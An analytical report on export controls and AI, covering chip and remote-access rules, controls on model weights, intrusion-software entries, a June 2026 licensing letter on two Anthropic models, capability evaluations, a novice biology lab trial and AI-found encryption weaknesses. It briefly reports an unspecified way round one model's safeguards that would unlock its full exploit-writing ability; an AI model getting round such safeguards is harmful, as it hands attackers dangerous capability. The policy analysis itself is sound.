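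Chips are still the easiest part of an AI system to control. An officer can read a data sheet, have a sample tested and count the boxes. The buyer is harder to check, because a Chinese company can order through a subsidiary elsewhere. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), American guidance bases the licence requirement on where the buyer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters, regardless of where the chips are going. Officials can also limit quantities. Under licence terms published in the Federal Register in January 2026, the amount of a chip that an exporter ships to China and Macau may not exceed half the amount it ships to American customers. The recipient must also screen its own customers to avoid giving prohibited users remote access.

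### Renting the chips instead of buying them

A company that cannot import an H100 chip may be able to rent one in another country. It can send its data over the internet, train its model there and download the result without importing any chips. American rules allowed this for years. The Bureau of Industry and Security advised in 2009 that providing computing capacity was not an export, and reaffirmed that view in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

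The United States partly closed this route on 19 November 2026 with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security that took effect at once. The rule requires a licence for the chips if the exporter knows that they are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will provide "significant" computing power to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. It does not declare remote access itself to be an export. Officials will decide applications case by case.

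Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for "significant" as a combined TPP of more than 12 million, or about 760 H100 chips at 15,824 each. That is small by the standards of the largest AI developers. At 40 percent of their peak speed, 760 H100s would need more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations, the figure that the United States once used to define the most advanced models. But they could train V3, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, in about five months. DeepSeek reported that training V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours on the H800, which has the same TPP as the H100.

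The rule counts facilities together if they are linked to share work. It also applies when a data centre changes its customers after buying the chips, even if its owner had no part in the original export. Data centres that already served such companies above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence. A company might still rent a little less than the threshold from each of several unconnected providers, and an officer reviewing one provider's application would not see the others.

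Commercial recommender systems, which choose what online shops and social media show their users, are exempt because the Bureau considers them a smaller threat. This exemption depends on what the customer does with the chips. A data centre operator can establish who owns a customer and how many chips it uses, but the same chips can be used to rank videos or train a language model. Unless the operator monitors the work, it has to rely on the customer's word.

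The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a high risk of diversion. Companies headquartered in the United States are excluded from this requirement. None of the five countries belongs to the Wassenaar Arrangement, so no regime commitment would have required them to control these chips. In 2024 the United States offered easier trade to countries that copied its controls. It now threatens governments that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and a lower standing in its licensing system. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) describes the aim as bringing remote access into line with existing limits on physical shipments. No regime has an equivalent control on remote access, so a data centre that used chips made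 without American technology would fall outside the control.

### The entry for model weights

The November rule also formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration had issued in January 2025. That rule set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips and added the first American entry for model weights, 4E091. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but the Trump administration announced that month that it would not enforce the rule, so the entry never had practical effect. The November rule deleted the entry but, Morrison Foerster notes, kept a licence exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide reach of American jurisdiction over foreign-made advanced chips.

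Entry 4E091 is still the most detailed attempt to describe a general AI model in a control list. It covered the weights of any unpublished model trained with 10²⁶ or more operations. (The rule's introduction has "more than" 10²⁶, a difference that hardly matters in practice.) A technical note explains how to count them. For each piece of training data, a simple network with *N* weights needs about 2*N* operations to produce an output and 4*N* more to work out how the weights should change. Training on *D* pieces of data therefore takes:

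Training operations = 6 × *N* × *D*

Training a model with 500 billion weights on 20 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) takes 6 × 10²⁵ operations, which would have left the model outside the entry. Training it on 40 trillion tokens would have taken 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, and the entry would have covered it. Both versions would have the same number of weights, so an officer could not tell them apart by examining the files. Officials can measure a lathe's accuracy by testing the lathe, but they can find out how many operations were used to train a model only from the developer's records.

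Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* explains that the Bureau chose training operations as its measure because it considered them a reasonable proxy for performance. Developers also set a budget of operations before training begins, so a company would know in advance whether it would need a licence. The Bureau set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations because weaker models were already stored around the world and available from foreign suppliers. It expected the next generation of models to significantly lower the barriers to dangerous activities. It also wrote that better measures might become available.

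Training compute becomes a weaker proxy for capability as training methods improve. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that private advances in algorithms had let developers of closed models get more advanced capabilities from the same computing resources. A later model trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations could therefore match one trained above that threshold and need no licence.

Counting the operations was also less simple than the formula suggests. If more than a tenth of a model's training used unpublished data generated by another model, 4E091 added the operations spent on generating that data and, if the other model's weights were unpublished, those spent on training it. Some models could therefore have been below 10²⁶ operations by a developer's count and above it by the Bureau's. But the entry had no way to lower its threshold as algorithms improved. The only part that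 could change excluded closed models that needed less training than the best published model, and the Bureau specified that this level should not fall as training became more efficient, so the entry could only have become narrower over time.

Under the rule, applications to export model weights to most of the world faced a presumption of denial. The Bureau reasoned that weights are easy to copy, so a single diversion could give a terrorist group permanent access to everything the model can do. Exporters could send weights to companies from 18 allies and partners without an individual licence if the recipients met security conditions. The rule put no new restrictions on customers elsewhere using the most advanced models through an application programming interface (API), which lets a program send questions to a model that stays on its developer's servers.

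### What publication removes from control

A developer could avoid 4E091 by publishing the weights, because export controls generally exclude published material. Wassenaar's lists do not apply to technology or software "in the public domain", meaning available without restrictions on further dissemination. The EU's list has the same exclusion, and American regulations similarly exempt "published" information. Excluding such material protects science and journalism, and requiring a licence for one buyer would achieve little when everyone else can download the item.

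Under the AI Diffusion Rule, a company would have needed a licence to send an AI model's weights to a laboratory in Brazil, but not to publish them online. *The Open-Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that this exclusion for published weights left most open AI development outside the controls, and that no government can effectively restrict a capability once the weights are public.

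When the Bureau wrote the rule, it knew of no published model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and it judged the best published models to be weaker than the best closed ones. It concluded that the benefits of open release, such as letting small research groups study a model's safety and small firms build translation tools, outweighed the risks for the time being. To keep developers from using a published model as a shortcut, it exempted a model derived from published weights only if the extra training was no more than 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or a quarter of the training needed to match the best published model, whichever was higher.

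Governments can make exceptions to the exclusion for published information. Since 2020, American rules have required a licence to post online certain files that a 3D printer or machine tool can use to make a firearm, even though posting would normally count as publication. A similar exception for weights would need a test that a developer could apply before release, because nobody can recall a file afterwards. The exception would also do little if only one country adopted it, since Chinese companies publish many of the strongest open models and China has no known control-list entry for weights.

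### Know-how

Where better algorithms can replace extra computing power, knowing how to train a model may matter more than any one set of weights. Export control lists mostly cover knowledge only in connection with an object. For instance, the current American text covers technology for developing or producing computers with an APP above 24, a lower threshold than the one for the computers themselves. No regime's list has an entry for methods of training AI models. Many of those methods are in published papers, and Wassenaar also exempts basic scientific research.

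China has gone further in naming AI techniques. In August 2020 it added several to its *Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export*, including speech recognition, text analysis and personalised content recommendation. The last of these gave Beijing a say in any sale of the video app TikTok, because its Chinese owner, ByteDance, would need permission to transfer the recommendation algorithm. Law360's *China Tightens Export Controls On AI, Biotech Technologies* reports that the commerce ministry has more recently announced that it would add 40 items in AI, biotechnology and solar power to a list of exports that companies must register beforehand. Registration gives the ministry a record of a sale, but the ministry will not necessarily assess the sale as it would a licence application.

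Broad descriptions like "text analysis" are hard to apply because they set no threshold between an advanced method and a textbook one. An officer can examine a contract to sell an algorithm or license a patent, but an engineer who changes employers may take the same knowledge abroad without any document.

### Intrusion software: a list entry for what code does

Governments have already tried to control software by its function. In December 2013, after reports that Western companies had sold spying tools to repressive governments, Wassenaar's members added controls related to "intrusion software". They defined this as software designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools or to defeat a device's protective measures. To meet the definition, the software must also extract data, alter data, or change how a program runs so that it carries out instructions from outside.

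The members knew that this definition describes a lot of code, including the samples that security researchers exchange every day. They therefore listed the systems and software specially designed to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, and the technology for developing intrusion software, but not intrusion software itself. They were targeting companies that sell complete spying systems to police forces.

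Researchers objected mainly to the control on technology. Someone who finds a flaw in a program often has to show how an attacker could exploit it before the maker will fix it, and that explanation can count as technology for developing intrusion software. If the researcher is in Canada and the maker is in California, sending the explanation is an export. When the US Commerce Department proposed its version of the control in May 2015, Google warned that it might need thousands of licences, or even tens of thousands, to keep reporting and fixing flaws. That autumn, uncertainty over the Japanese rules led Hewlett-Packard to withdraw from a hacking contest in Tokyo where participants demonstrate flaws so that companies can repair them.

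The United States did not adopt its proposal and went back to Wassenaar to renegotiate, with the security researcher Katie Moussouris among its advisers. In December 2017 the members narrowed the entries on systems and software by replacing operation and communication with "command and control", and exempted tools that only deliver authorised updates. They also added a note excluding "vulnerability disclosure" and "cyber incident response" from the technology entry, and the current American text reproduces that note. American controls took effect in March 2022, more than eight years after the original decision.

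The episode shows that a regime can list software by its function and later correct a bad definition. But the correction took four years, even before Russia began blocking new entries, and an AI developer may release several generations of models in that time. The corrected text also depends partly on purpose, which control lists exist largely to spare officials from judging. For example, two researchers can send the same explanation of a flaw, and one needs a licence because the explanation is not part of a disclosure.

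An entry for AI models that can find and exploit flaws would have the same difficulty to a greater degree, because defenders want that ability to repair their own systems. The existing entries probably would not cover a general model anyway, because they apply to software "specially designed" for intrusion, and developers design general models to answer questions and write all kinds of code. They might cover a model that a company adapted specifically to run attacks.

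### Two models controlled by name

In June 2026 the US government tried to control an AI capability that had no entry on a control list. On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person, anywhere in the world, could access two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites public reports that another company had warned officials of a way round the safeguards that could give users the models' full ability to find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. Anthropic considered the weaknesses minor and common to other models. It could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everybody.

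The department used an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells a company that a particular export needs a licence. Such letters are the American form of the catch-all control, and officials have often used them for sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to named Chinese buyers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) describes this letter's breadth as unprecedented. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) reports that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had stretched laws on the transfer of technology to cover merely using a model.

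Mayer Brown identifies two weak points in the department's legal case. The department had never treated a model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. By law, technology means information needed to develop, produce or use some other item, and the department did not specify in its letter which item that was. The department also treated access through an API as a release of technology, despite its earlier opinions on cloud services and a bill in Congress to give it power over remote access. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to have the order set aside.

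On 26 June a second letter exempted certain trusted partners from the controls on Mythos 5, and on 30 June the Commerce Department ended the controls on both models, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026). In Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026), Lutnick links the decision to a new evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the models.

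Naming a product is the fastest kind of control, and a designer cannot avoid it by staying below a threshold. But it does not cover a rival's model with the same abilities, or the next version from the same company. The quantum computer entry spread because it gave thresholds that other governments could copy, whereas a private letter about two models contains nothing they could apply to their own developers. Mayer Brown suggests that the department could publish technical parameters in a temporary category in American rules for items not yet on the list. Officials would then have to decide which tests of a model's abilities to rely on.

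### One model, four regimes

The four regimes already list some specialised software. The MTCR covers programs specially designed to model and simulate missile systems. The Australia Group covers software for machines that assemble genetic material, if the software can design and build working genetic elements from digital sequence data. An AI model built for either task might fit an existing entry.

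A general-purpose model is harder to fit into a control list, although its abilities may concern every regime. One user might ask it about the vibration of a centrifuge rotor, which concerns the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and another about rocket guidance. A third might ask how to make a pathogen spread more easily, and a fourth might ask for code to break into a power company's network. The model's weights, file size and number of training operations are the same in each case, and a list entry has no control parameter for the request, which is the only thing that differs.

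Each regime could write an entry based on its own test of dangerous ability. Developers would then face the lathe maker's problem in all four regimes. A model could be above the threshold in one regime and below it in another, and developers would have to repeat the tests whenever they changed the model.

Existing control lists can sometimes apply to a model's answers. If a model gives a foreign user the unpublished design of a listed centrifuge part, that is arguably an export of controlled technology, though the law does not make clear whether the exporter is the developer, the company running the server or the user. But a model learns largely from public text, and its answers often combine facts that are each exempt because they are published. The user still gains the expertise to select the right facts, put them in order and correct mistakes along the way. An engineer who went abroad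 to give a weapons programme the same help could need a licence for technical assistance, but no regime has decided how to treat a model that provides it.

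## Who is told when an AI system shows a dangerous capability

Before a regime can decide how to treat a model that gives expert help to a weapons programme, some government has to learn that the model can do this. Licensing officers learn of a suspicious buyer when the buyer places an order, but there is no order to notice when a model turns out to be good at breaking encryption. Staff at the company that trained the model usually find out first, while testing it before release, and the response depends on whom they tell.

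### Who makes the discovery

Developers run capability evaluations, which test what a model can do or help a person do, and compare the results with thresholds in their own safety policies. On 1 September 2026 OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI planned a broad release but would at first give only trusted testers access to the model's strongest cybersecurity abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

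Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, a lower one for help with known kinds of weapon and a higher one for novel kinds. In September 2026 it treated Claude Opus 5.5 as reaching the lower threshold in the model's system card, a report on its tests. In November the company judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher one. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that such tests would warn of a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

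Each company makes these judgements on its own scale. OpenAI's "critical" level does not convert to an Anthropic threshold, so an official cannot use these ratings to compare the two companies' models. Companies also have a commercial interest in judging a model to be below a threshold, because a model above it needs safeguards that cost money and annoy customers.

Governments also test models. In the United States, this is done by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, and the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them down, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models. Britain has the AI Security Institute.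 Nonprofit evaluators such as METR also test models, usually under agreements with the developer that specify what they may publish. A rival company can also report a finding. In June 2026, another company's warning led to the letter restricting Mythos 5 and Fable 5.

### A trial with 153 beginners

Most evaluations of biological risk are written tests. A model that answers virologists' questions correctly may still be of little use to someone with no laboratory experience. Governments worry most about such people because experts need less help.

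Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI models help novices do biology in a real laboratory. They recruited 153 people around Boston with almost no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. Both groups could search the internet, and one could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that screen for dangerous requests. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone on five tasks that together approximated making a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks used a harmless virus. The main outcome was how many participants completed the three core tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

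| Result | With models | Internet only | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.76 |
| Grew cells successfully | 68.8% | 55.3% | 0.06 |
| Grew cells successfully, among people who attended at least 35 of 39 sessions | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) | 0.025 |

P is the chance of a result at least this favourable to the models if they made no difference. At the usual threshold of 0.05, the models did not significantly help people complete the core tasks. The only significant gain was in growing cells, among people who attended regularly.

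The trial's finding of "no significant difference" leaves open whether the models helped. Only nine people in the whole trial completed the core tasks, so the main comparison is very uncertain. The results are compatible with the models cutting the success rate by three quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 and 40 percent. At the rates they observed, they estimate the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

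More detailed measures somewhat favoured the group with models. When the researchers split the tasks into 22 steps, that group was ahead at 21 of them. After seeing the low completion rates, the researchers also added a statistical analysis that pooled all the tasks. The estimated improvement on a typical task was about 1.4 times, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models gave good step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often gave wrong sequences and reagents for assembling DNA. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

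The organisers made the work easier than it would be in real life by supplying the equipment and materials, which a real beginner would have to find and buy, and by splitting it into separate tasks. But participants had only four hours' training in using models, and 40 percent of those with access never uploaded a picture of their work for advice, so a more practised user might have got more out of the same models.

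The larger problem is that the models tested are now old. The trial began with Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, and included GPT-5 only for about the last two weeks. By the time the results appeared in February 2026, developers had replaced most of these models, and they have since released several more generations. Later in 2026, unreleased models found weaknesses in the mathematics of encryption. Skill at mathematics does not prove that a model can guide a beginner through hands-on work, but the trial offers little reassurance about models that did not exist when it took place. Hong and colleagues caution against using it as an estimate of the worst case.

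Before the researchers published their results, an advisory board of specialists in biosecurity, virology and national security weighed the risks and authorised publication. Licensing officers in every country could therefore read the findings at the same time. The decision was easy because the result was mildly reassuring, but it would have been harder if half the beginners had succeeded.

### What the law requires developers to report

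Legal duties to report mostly begin when something goes wrong. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. The Act defines a serious incident by its consequences, such as a death or the disruption of critical infrastructure, so an alarming test result does not count by itself.

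The AI Office can learn of test results in other ways. Developers that signed the Act's voluntary code of practice promised to send the office a report on a model's serious risks before putting the model on the EU market. Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to enforce its power to demand information and evaluate models itself, but it has to know which model to ask about, and it may never learn of one that stays inside an American company. If the AI Office receives a worrying result, the Act does not require it to tell the officials in another Commission department who manage the EU's dual-use list.

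California's law on frontier models, SB 53, has applied since January 2026. It requires large developers to regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of how they assess catastrophic risks from internal use of their models. They must also report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The office may therefore have information about a model that no arms control delegation has seen.

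President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set a broader federal rule, which required developers of the largest models to share their safety test results with the government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and what federal agencies now learn appears to depend heavily on agreements and private conversations with the companies.

Laws on software flaws have shorter deadlines. Since 2021, China has required makers of network products to report flaws in them to its industry ministry within two days. From September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act is due to give manufacturers 24 hours to report a flaw that attackers are actively exploiting. Both duties fall on the maker of the flawed product, so a developer whose model finds a flaw in another company's product does not have to report it under either law.

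No law described here requires a developer to inform an export control regime or a treaty body. If the developer reports at all, it reports to a government, which decides whether anyone else should know.

### The cryptographic weaknesses of 2026

Much of the encryption that protects bank payments and private messages relies on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. In 2026, AI models found new ways to attack some of these problems, and the companies handled their findings in two very different ways.

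Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, and another on a reduced version of AES, a very widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use, so publishing the details let researchers study them without helping criminals.

Other findings did bear on systems in use, and the public learned of them in stages.

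| When | Who learned of it | What they learned |
|---|---|---|
| From summer 2026 | The NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Companies were making faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption |
| 2 December | The public | American AI companies had made discoveries affecting some encryption in use |
| 5 December | The public | Anthropic and OpenAI had found the weaknesses separately |

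The first row relies on VandeHei, who writes that Google also reported progress, to a lesser extent. The companies had not broken the encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. VandeHei also writes that the administration asked them to pause this research, partly because intelligence officials feared that China might steal it, and that it is unclear whether all of them paused. Barrett (2026), in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, reports that the NSA disputes accounts that it asked for a pause.

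Official warnings about the encryption flaws that Anthropic's and OpenAI's models found were hard to interpret. On 2 December three federal bodies, including the NSA, said there was no immediate and widespread threat. In its own notice the same day, the NSA called the flaws "a significant threat" to the encryption that guards sensitive data. Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026).

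Three days later, in a joint statement, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said they had promptly reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when". They named no affected algorithm and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They said the weaknesses do not affect the post-quantum standards, which cover a newer kind of encryption based on different mathematics. Both companies plan to move their own systems to this encryption by mid-2027. American and British authorities had set a goal of upgrading by the start of 2031, according to ABC News' *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses* (2026).

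There are good reasons to tell a government first. A company that finds a flaw in a program can warn the program's maker, but no single maker can repair a weakness in mathematics that banks, hospitals and phone companies all use. A government can reach many of these organizations at once. The companies also gave useful advice without revealing the method, because anyone can move to post-quantum encryption without knowing which older algorithm is weak. Governments that kept quiet about Novichok agents in the 1990s had no such advice to offer, and the agents stayed off the chemical schedules for about 25 years.

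The companies told only the US government, which had a conflict of interest because one of its agencies, the NSA, breaks codes. A weakness known only to the NSA and two companies is valuable to the NSA for as long as other countries keep using the affected encryption. In December, sooner than the companies expected, the NSA urged everyone to upgrade, which is evidence against the suspicion that it wanted to keep this advantage. But months had passed since the first private conversations, and the public record does not show whether any ally was told during that time, or what a foreign bank might have done differently if it had known.

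The Wassenaar Arrangement is the export control regime that comes closest to covering this case. Its lists include products designed to defeat encryption and the know-how for developing them, and an unpublished method of attack could arguably count as such know-how. A company might then need a licence to explain the method to a colleague abroad. But Russia is a member, so the United States has strong reason not to describe the method to the other members.

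Anthropic and OpenAI argue that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. If they are right, secrecy gives users time to upgrade but cannot contain the danger for long, and governments that have not heard the warning lose some of that time.

### AI on the agendas of the regimes and treaty bodies

None of these bodies runs a system for receiving findings about particular models, though several have discussed AI in general. At its plenary in June 2026, the Australia Group noted both the benefits and the risks of AI, and participants exchanged case studies of research that could be misused. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026) described the subject discussed as the proliferation risks of emerging technologies, including AI. The Group also updated its control lists that year, but neither its statement nor Japan's connects the updates with AI.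 The Strategist's *AI, arms control and the new cold war* (2023) had already proposed expanding the Group's responsibilities to cover language models that could help weapon-makers.

The OPCW has studied AI for longer. It held a conference on AI with Morocco in Rabat in October 2024, and a working group of its Scientific Advisory Board began studying the subject on 1 January 2025, according to the OPCW (2025). The group finished its report, OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), in March 2026. Slides from the OPCW (2026) show that the group's questions included what AI newly makes possible and what signs might reveal misuse. Its four subgroups covered topics from the prediction and production of chemicals to the reliability of data.

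Such advice can help inspectors recognise a new kind of programme. It cannot serve as a warning about a particular model, because the working group took some 15 months and developers may replace a model sooner than that. The OPCW's great advantage is that it reaches countries outside the Australia Group, such as China. The working group held its second meeting at an AI cooperation centre in Shanghai, according to OPCW's *Summary of the Second Meeting* (2025). But a government would hesitate to bring a sensitive finding to a body with that reach, since every party might hear it.

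The Biological Weapons Convention has no scientific board. Its parties have been negotiating a permanent mechanism for reviewing science and technology, along with other measures, in a working group that has to report to a review conference in 2027. The group's December 2025 session closed without a final report, according to CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025). In February 2026, according to CBW Events' *Slow progress at the Eighth Session and some reflections on science advice* (2026), the Russian delegation suggested that delegates were only giving the text a "first reading", which the chair firmly rejected. Later that year CBW Events (2026) counted ten working days left for the group, after fifty on substantive matters. The United Nations' *Session Program* (2026) listed the tenth session for 7–11 December.

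Scientists have already tried out such a body, using AI as the test topic. In February 2024 the InterAcademy Partnership (IAP), a network of science academies, brought 38 experts from 32 countries to Trieste to act as a scientific advisory body for the convention. They called for a continuous review of trends in AI, according to the IAP report. In August 2026 the UN's disarmament research institute held further discussions on how a lasting mechanism might work (UNIDIR, 2026). Experts are evidently available, but governments have not agreed. AI has also entered the convention's diplomacy as a tool for verification. In 2025 the United States encouraged other countries to join an American-led initiative to use it for this purpose, according to SIPRI.

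The clearest evidence for the Nuclear Suppliers Group and the MTCR is their public lists, which have no known entry for a general-purpose model. Members may have discussed the subject in confidence.

States have gone furthest towards new rules on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. On 21 November 2026 the 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons gave a group of government experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to draw up an international instrument. They put off deciding whether it will be legally binding, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

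In October Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the relevant committee, had proposed a stronger version, with 15 days of negotiation in each of the two years and a "draft protocol" by 2028, which would have pointed to a binding treaty. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, adds that seven countries wanted a draft a year earlier, and that 163 states voted for a UN resolution on such weapons that month. According to Jurist, campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. But the convention works by consensus, so those states could not outvote the United States, which preferred voluntary norms, and Russia, which argued that the existing laws of war already cover these weapons.

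Whatever the experts produce will concern how armed forces choose targets, and it may not apply to a model that runs on a company's server and answers questions about toxins.

### One model, two dangers

Suppose an American developer is testing an unreleased general-purpose model. Its biology team concludes that the model could help a beginner through most of the steps of producing a toxin listed in both the Australia Group's control list and Schedule 1 of the Chemical Weapons Convention. The same week, its security team finds that the model can break into control software that power companies use in many countries. Senior staff see both reports and delay the release.

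The company tells the Center for AI Standards and Innovation about both findings, and the NSA about the software finding. It also warns the software's maker, which starts work on a fix. California's emergency office may read about both risks in the next regular summary. The Commerce Department could already send another letter like the one in June, requiring a licence before foreigners use the model. Federal officials could also warn American power companies and suppliers of laboratory equipment.

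Whether other governments are told depends on the US government, which would probably tell Britain and its other closest intelligence partners first. Intelligence agencies have also issued general warnings publicly. In June 2026, agencies warned businesses in a joint statement that they had months, not years, to prepare for attacks using advanced AI, according to NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*. Such warnings give the conclusion without identifying the model, the test or the software concerned.

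The other bodies would hear much less.

| Body | Would it hear? | What could it do? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Both findings, if the developer prepares to sell the model in the EU | Demand information and restrict the model in the EU |
| Australia Group | The toxin finding, if a participant raises it | Alert licensing officers; change its lists if all agree |
| Wassenaar Arrangement | Possibly the software finding, but Russia would hear it too | Add a list entry, unless a member objects |
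| Nuclear Suppliers Group and MTCR | Probably neither | Little, unless someone also tests the model on their subjects |
| OPCW | The toxin finding, if a party raises it | Consult its scientific advisers; inspect declared facilities, but not the model |
| Biological Weapons Convention | The toxin finding, if a party raises it | Give the parties a place to consult one another |
| 1540 Committee | Neither, unless a state reports it | Help states improve their laws |
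| Experts on autonomous weapons | Neither | Nothing, because the model selects no targets |

The Australia Group is the most useful of these for the toxin. Its participants already exchange warnings in confidence, and Russia and China are not among them. But its next plenary is in mid-2027, so an American official who wanted to act sooner would have to raise the matter at the smaller meeting due in Bratislava before then, or write to the other participants. The Group could do nothing about the power companies, so participants that also belong to Wassenaar would have to hear about those from someone else, quite possibly through different officials in the same ministry.

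A licensing officer in Germany might receive an application to export a fermenter to a small trading company that employs no biologists. The officer might once have found the lack of biologists somewhat reassuring. The toxin finding makes that less reassuring, but it changes nothing on the application form, and Germany has refused no export that would appear in a denial notification. If the American warning goes only to intelligence services, the officer will probably approve the sale, still assuming that a buyer without biologists is less of a risk.

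A supplier in Brazil is even less likely to hear of a dangerous capability. Of the export control regimes, Brazil belongs only to the Nuclear Suppliers Group and the MTCR, which have no particular reason to discuss toxins or power stations. Brazilian power companies may run the vulnerable software. They would learn of the flaw when the software's maker releases a patch, but they would not be told that a model can find similar flaws.

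The nuclear group is silent for a different reason. A model that is unusually good at biology and at attacking software might also be good at engineering problems that matter for centrifuges, and nobody in the example tested this. A nuclear supplier who knew of the other two results would have reason to ask for such a test, but the group would not know about them.

If the developer had already published the model's weights, most reasons for confidentiality would be weaker. An evaluator could announce that the model was dangerous without giving anyone new access, although it would still need to withhold the prompts that produced the worst answers. Every body in the table could receive the warning on the same day. Governments could no longer restrict the model itself, but they could respond by watching orders for laboratory equipment more closely and pressing power companies to repair their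 software.

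## Proposals for joining the regimes up

Governments outside a regime may not receive the warnings shared within it, and reformers have proposed ways of connecting the regimes since at least 2001. Some want to merge the regimes or make it easier for them to meet, while others would replace them with a new one, either for a smaller group of states or for every state. Many officials think the regimes work better as separate bodies.

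### One regime in place of four

In 2001 an American study group recommended merging the regimes over the medium to long term, beginning with those against weapons of mass destruction, according to the Acronym Institute. The University of Georgia's Center for International Trade and Security took up the idea in *Roadmap to Reform*, a 2004 report by Gahlaut and colleagues. Two of the centre's researchers had already argued for a merger in an article of April 2003 that shares the report's subtitle. Beck and Gahlaut, in *Creating a New Multilateral Export Control Regime*, reason as follows:

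1. Iraq built much of its weapons capability by buying components through gaps in Western export controls, more than by smuggling or theft.
2. The four regimes cannot close such gaps, because their commitments are informal, members need not disclose everything they approve or refuse, and any one of them can block a decision.
3. These faults will get worse as the membership becomes more diverse, and small procedural changes will not cure them.
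4. Governments should therefore create a single regime with binding commitments and some form of majority voting.

Governments would first set up a shared secretariat in Vienna, where the regimes would all hold their plenaries after a joint meeting of all their members. Governments would then use the joint meeting to negotiate the new regime, in which an item's suppliers would have more votes than transit states on whether to list it.

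Members would also sort buyers into three tiers. They would sell no controlled technology to the first tier, and would need approval from two-thirds of members to sell to the second. Each government would decide for itself on sales to the third, but would report those it approved. If China had joined, and the company that wanted the German lathe had been in the second tier, a Chinese manufacturer would have needed the same two-thirds approval to supply a similar lathe.

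Some officials objected that a merger would pull every regime down to the lowest standard its members could accept. Beck and Gahlaut reply that consensus already does this, and that governments would keep the old regimes until they were satisfied with the new one. Keeping the old regimes makes the negotiation fairly safe to attempt, but it does not make success likely. Each existing member would have to accept the new rules explicitly, so a country that benefits from its veto would have to give it up voluntarily. The others could go ahead without that country, but the result would be a club of like-minded countries rather than a merger.

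Majority voting might also achieve less than its supporters hope. In January 2001 Russia shipped nuclear fuel to India, and 32 of the 34 members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group considered this inconsistent with Russia's commitments. Beck and Gahlaut cite the case to show how little members can do under the present rules. But a formal vote of 32 to 2 would not have stopped the shipment. Beck and Gahlaut's scheme would then have allowed members to expel Russia, although expulsion would have released it from its remaining commitments.

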